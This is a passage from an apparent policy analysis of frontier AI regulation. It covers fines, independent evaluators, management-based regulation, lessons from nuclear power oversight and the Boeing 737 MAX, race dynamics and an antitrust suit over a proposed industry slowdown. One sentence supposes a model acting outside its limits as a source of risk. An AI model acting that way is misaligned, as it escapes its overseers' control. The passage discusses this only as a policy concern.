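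New York's higher fine of $3 million for later violations makes little difference, because the state would have to prove 85 separate violations before the total passed $250 million. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matched its third, its 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion and the fine could reach $1.5 billion. A 17% chance of paying that would bring the expected fine above $250 million.

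Even 17% may be optimistic, since the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules. A developer can also be fined only if the release is illegal, and one that follows a weak safety framework may face no fine under the American rules.

This calculation leaves out several things a real board would consider. Customers and staff may leave a company that broke the law, even if the model never causes a disaster. A regulator may also order the company to withdraw the model. If Anthropic earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and a ban stopped all of it, one week would cost about $256 million at the third quarter's rate, slightly more than the expected fine needed to make delay financially worthwhile. Directors must also consider their duty of loyalty.

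A large fine can also lead companies to run useless tests. With a $1 billion fine and a 50% chance of paying it, a company saves money by delaying even if p is zero, that is, even if the extra testing does nothing for safety. A board that weighs all the harm can skip such a test, but a company under a strict rule has to run it. So large penalties are most useful when the regulator is confident that the rule is sound.

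### Outside checks and changes of leadership

The European Commission has much stronger rights to information than the investigators invited to examine the Hugging Face incident had. Yet the investigators published their findings within about five weeks of the first disclosure, and by early December the public had learned more from them than from any regulator. A company can delay handing over information for a long time even when an authority has a legal right to it, as California's attorney general says OpenAI did with his subpoenas.

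David Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, disputes Anthropic's comparison of its evaluators to bank examiners. His *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government backs them with serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can report a bad practice but cannot punish it. The evaluator may also have a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic happy. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, puts Accenture's contract at $1 billion over five years.

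Companies can easily change their own rules, even without new owners. Musk's xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation within about a year, OpenAI removed its profit cap, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, all under the leaders who had made the commitments. Amodei anticipated part of this problem in June 2025, when he wrote that companies might lose their incentive to be open about safety as models became more powerful, so laws might have to supply it, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

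Government policy can also change with new leaders. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for risk management in the development of the most capable models, and President Trump rescinded it. A statute is more durable because only a legislature can repeal it, though Congress could override the state laws. OpenAI's restructuring agreements fall between internal governance and external regulation. The mission-only duty is a company rule, but OpenAI agreed to it with two attorneys general, so a new chief executive could not quietly abandon it.

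### The case against relying on regulators

The strongest objection to regulation is that regulators often know less than the companies they regulate, as Coglianese and Crum point out. They add that AI varies too much and changes too fast for one fixed set of technical standards. David Sacks has objected that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation, which is true, although few of them change as quickly as AI.

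Others suspect that the leading companies want rules to hold back their competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this raising rivals' costs. Anthropic volunteers to admit evaluators and then asks governments to require the same of everyone else. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites the economist George Stigler, who argued decades ago that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

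A companion article, Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), argues that a company gives some evidence of sincerity when it accepts a costly restriction alone, but much less when it asks the state to restrict its competitors, because it may gain from that restriction.

How much regulation helps incumbents depends on who has to comply. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company of that size can afford an annual audit, so the objection has more force against licensing than against audits and incident reports.

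Some critics would leave development unregulated. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes that courts apply existing liability law to AI, that frontier developers disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks, and that states be barred for three years from passing certain kinds of AI law. This approach would avoid writing technical rules too early. But liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability.

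### Management-based regulation

Under management-based regulation, the state requires each company to plan how it will control its risks, then checks the plan and whether the company follows it. Coglianese and Crum recommend this approach for AI. They compare it to a leash, which allows some movement but needs a person holding the other end. It works roughly as follows:

1. The company identifies what its product could do wrong.
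2. It writes procedures to prevent or limit each kind of harm.
3. It follows them and keeps records.
4. It corrects the plan when tests or incidents reveal a weakness.
5. A regulator or outside auditor inspects the plan and the records.

The regulator needs to know enough about the technology to recognise a poor plan, but not as much as the company does. California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice largely follow this model.

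The approach has worked in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found toxic air pollution fell in states that required factories to plan how to prevent it. Foodborne illness also decreased after regulators made food producers identify where contamination could enter their processes and control those points.

These results may not carry over to catastrophic AI risk. Food poisoning is common enough that officials can count cases and discover that a plan has failed. An AI developer might follow a bad plan for years without a disaster, so inspectors would have to judge the plan on its reasoning and on smaller incidents. thezvi doubts that a law could define risk reports so that a determined company could not game them. Coglianese and Crum suggest tighter control where a system has already caused trouble, including monitoring it more often or requiring the regulator to approve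 the company's plan.

They would also add fixed rules for problems whose cause is well understood. For example, a mandatory check of the internet connection before every hacking test would take little effort, be easy to audit, and require no theory of how dangerous the model is.

### Nuclear power and the 737 MAX

Nuclear power offers some of the best evidence that companies can police one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades confidential but reports them to the operators' chief executives, who can see how their plants compare with others. The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance.

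Operators accepted this partly because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. American reactors produced about 56% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002. Output is not a direct measure of safety, but it rose partly because there were fewer breakdowns and emergency shutdowns. INPO deserves only part of the credit, because growing experience and stricter government rules also contributed.

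INPO works alongside a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has its own inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO added to the pressure on the plant's owner, whose top executives left the following year. Joseph Rees concluded in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, that its influence depended heavily on having the NRC's power behind it.

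A regulator is more independent than an employee, but it can give way to commercial pressure too, as the NRC has. In late 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut by December 31 so that workers could look for cracks. The owner wanted to wait, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March workers found that acid had eaten about six inches into the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's own inspector general found that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

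AI companies would find it harder to copy INPO. In INPO's early years, most nuclear operators had regional monopolies, so they could share their failures without losing customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. Independent evaluators avoid that problem, but they lack the influence that a chief executive's peers have.

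Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) inspection of aircraft. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this work at the company.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing wanted to avoid costly simulator training for pilots and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if such training was required. It made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

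A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of problems and had not reported them. It also found that, after the first crash, the FAA had estimated the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a repair. The agency still let the aircraft fly. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months.

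The FAA had the legal power to withhold approval, but it depended on the manufacturer for information and did not act firmly enough on what it did know. AI regulators could easily end up in the same position, because only a few companies have the staff and computers to test frontier models thoroughly. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with their work. Illinois's audit law, by contrast, lets developers choose their own auditors.

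Both industries combine company checks with a regulator, and nuclear power seems to have done it better. The NRC has inspectors working inside every plant, so it can compare a company's reports with what the inspectors see. An AI regulator would probably need its own technical staff inside AI developers, or at least the right to question evaluators without the developer's permission.

### Why one company's restraint may fail

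Even a board that cares only about the public may release a dangerous model if it expects a rival to release a similar one. In the earlier example, a delay that cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point was worth $1 billion to the public. Suppose the danger comes from criminals who would use any capable model. If a rival's model is already on sale, the same delay might lower the risk by only 0.2 points, a benefit worth $200 million. That is less than the delay's $300 million cost, so a board that counts the cost in full would release the model.

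If the danger is that a model will act outside its limits, each model adds a risk of its own whatever rivals do, so a delay by one company still helps. "Others will do it anyway" is therefore a much better argument about misuse than about a model's own behaviour.

A law that applies to all developers also reduces the cost of delay, because customers cannot switch to a rival that released early. If delay cost each company $100 million instead of $300 million, the expected fine would only have to exceed $50 million. A $1 billion EU fine would then be enough if the chance of paying it were more than 5%, down from 25%. New York's $1 million fine would still be too small.

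The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that has four possible outcomes:

- both players are content to pause
- both race
- both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat
- the leader pauses, and the player behind uses the time to catch up

A national law is most useful in the third case, if both players are in the same country. Each can safely wait because the state will punish the other for cheating. Hindustan Times' *Violates antitrust laws* reports that staff at several leading laboratories described something like this case in July 2026, when they signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

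American law cannot bind Chinese developers. Amodei told Good Morning America in June that a pause would work only if all relevant players, including geopolitical adversaries, agreed to it and others could verify it. Verification would be difficult because, from outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks much like one where a model is answering customers' questions. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them.

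Anthropic's delay is a small test of whether one company can slow down alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Investors did not seem alarmed. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei published his essay. But Anthropic had released new models earlier in November, so it was not giving up current sales. The delay is some evidence that a leading company can wait a few weeks, but weaker evidence that it could wait a year.

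### Antitrust and joint restraint

Competitors could try to solve the problem by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their effects, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

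A plain agreement to develop AI more slowly could count as an output restriction, and companies probably could not then defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

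On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with other governments, including China's. Because some of this was legally difficult, he asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly supported him the same day.

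Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California, asking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

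That is a fair summary of the 1978 ruling, but the plaintiffs still have to prove there was an agreement. An essay and some approving replies on social media are weak evidence of one, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI went on releasing frontier models. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show what subscribers lost. Even so, the suit could make company lawyers wary of discussions with rivals about a common limit on training.

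The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for one, or for new legislation, to begin. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes ways to structure safety talks without one. A broad exemption would let companies discuss how fast to develop their products, and they could use the same meetings to limit competition for profit.

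AI companies can do much without an antitrust exemption. Each can decide independently to admit evaluators or delay its models. Holland & Knight suggests that courts would view companies more favorably if they funded safety research together but set their own timetables. Companies may also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying even if its aim is to limit competition. Such a law would also bind developers that had refused to join a voluntary agreement.
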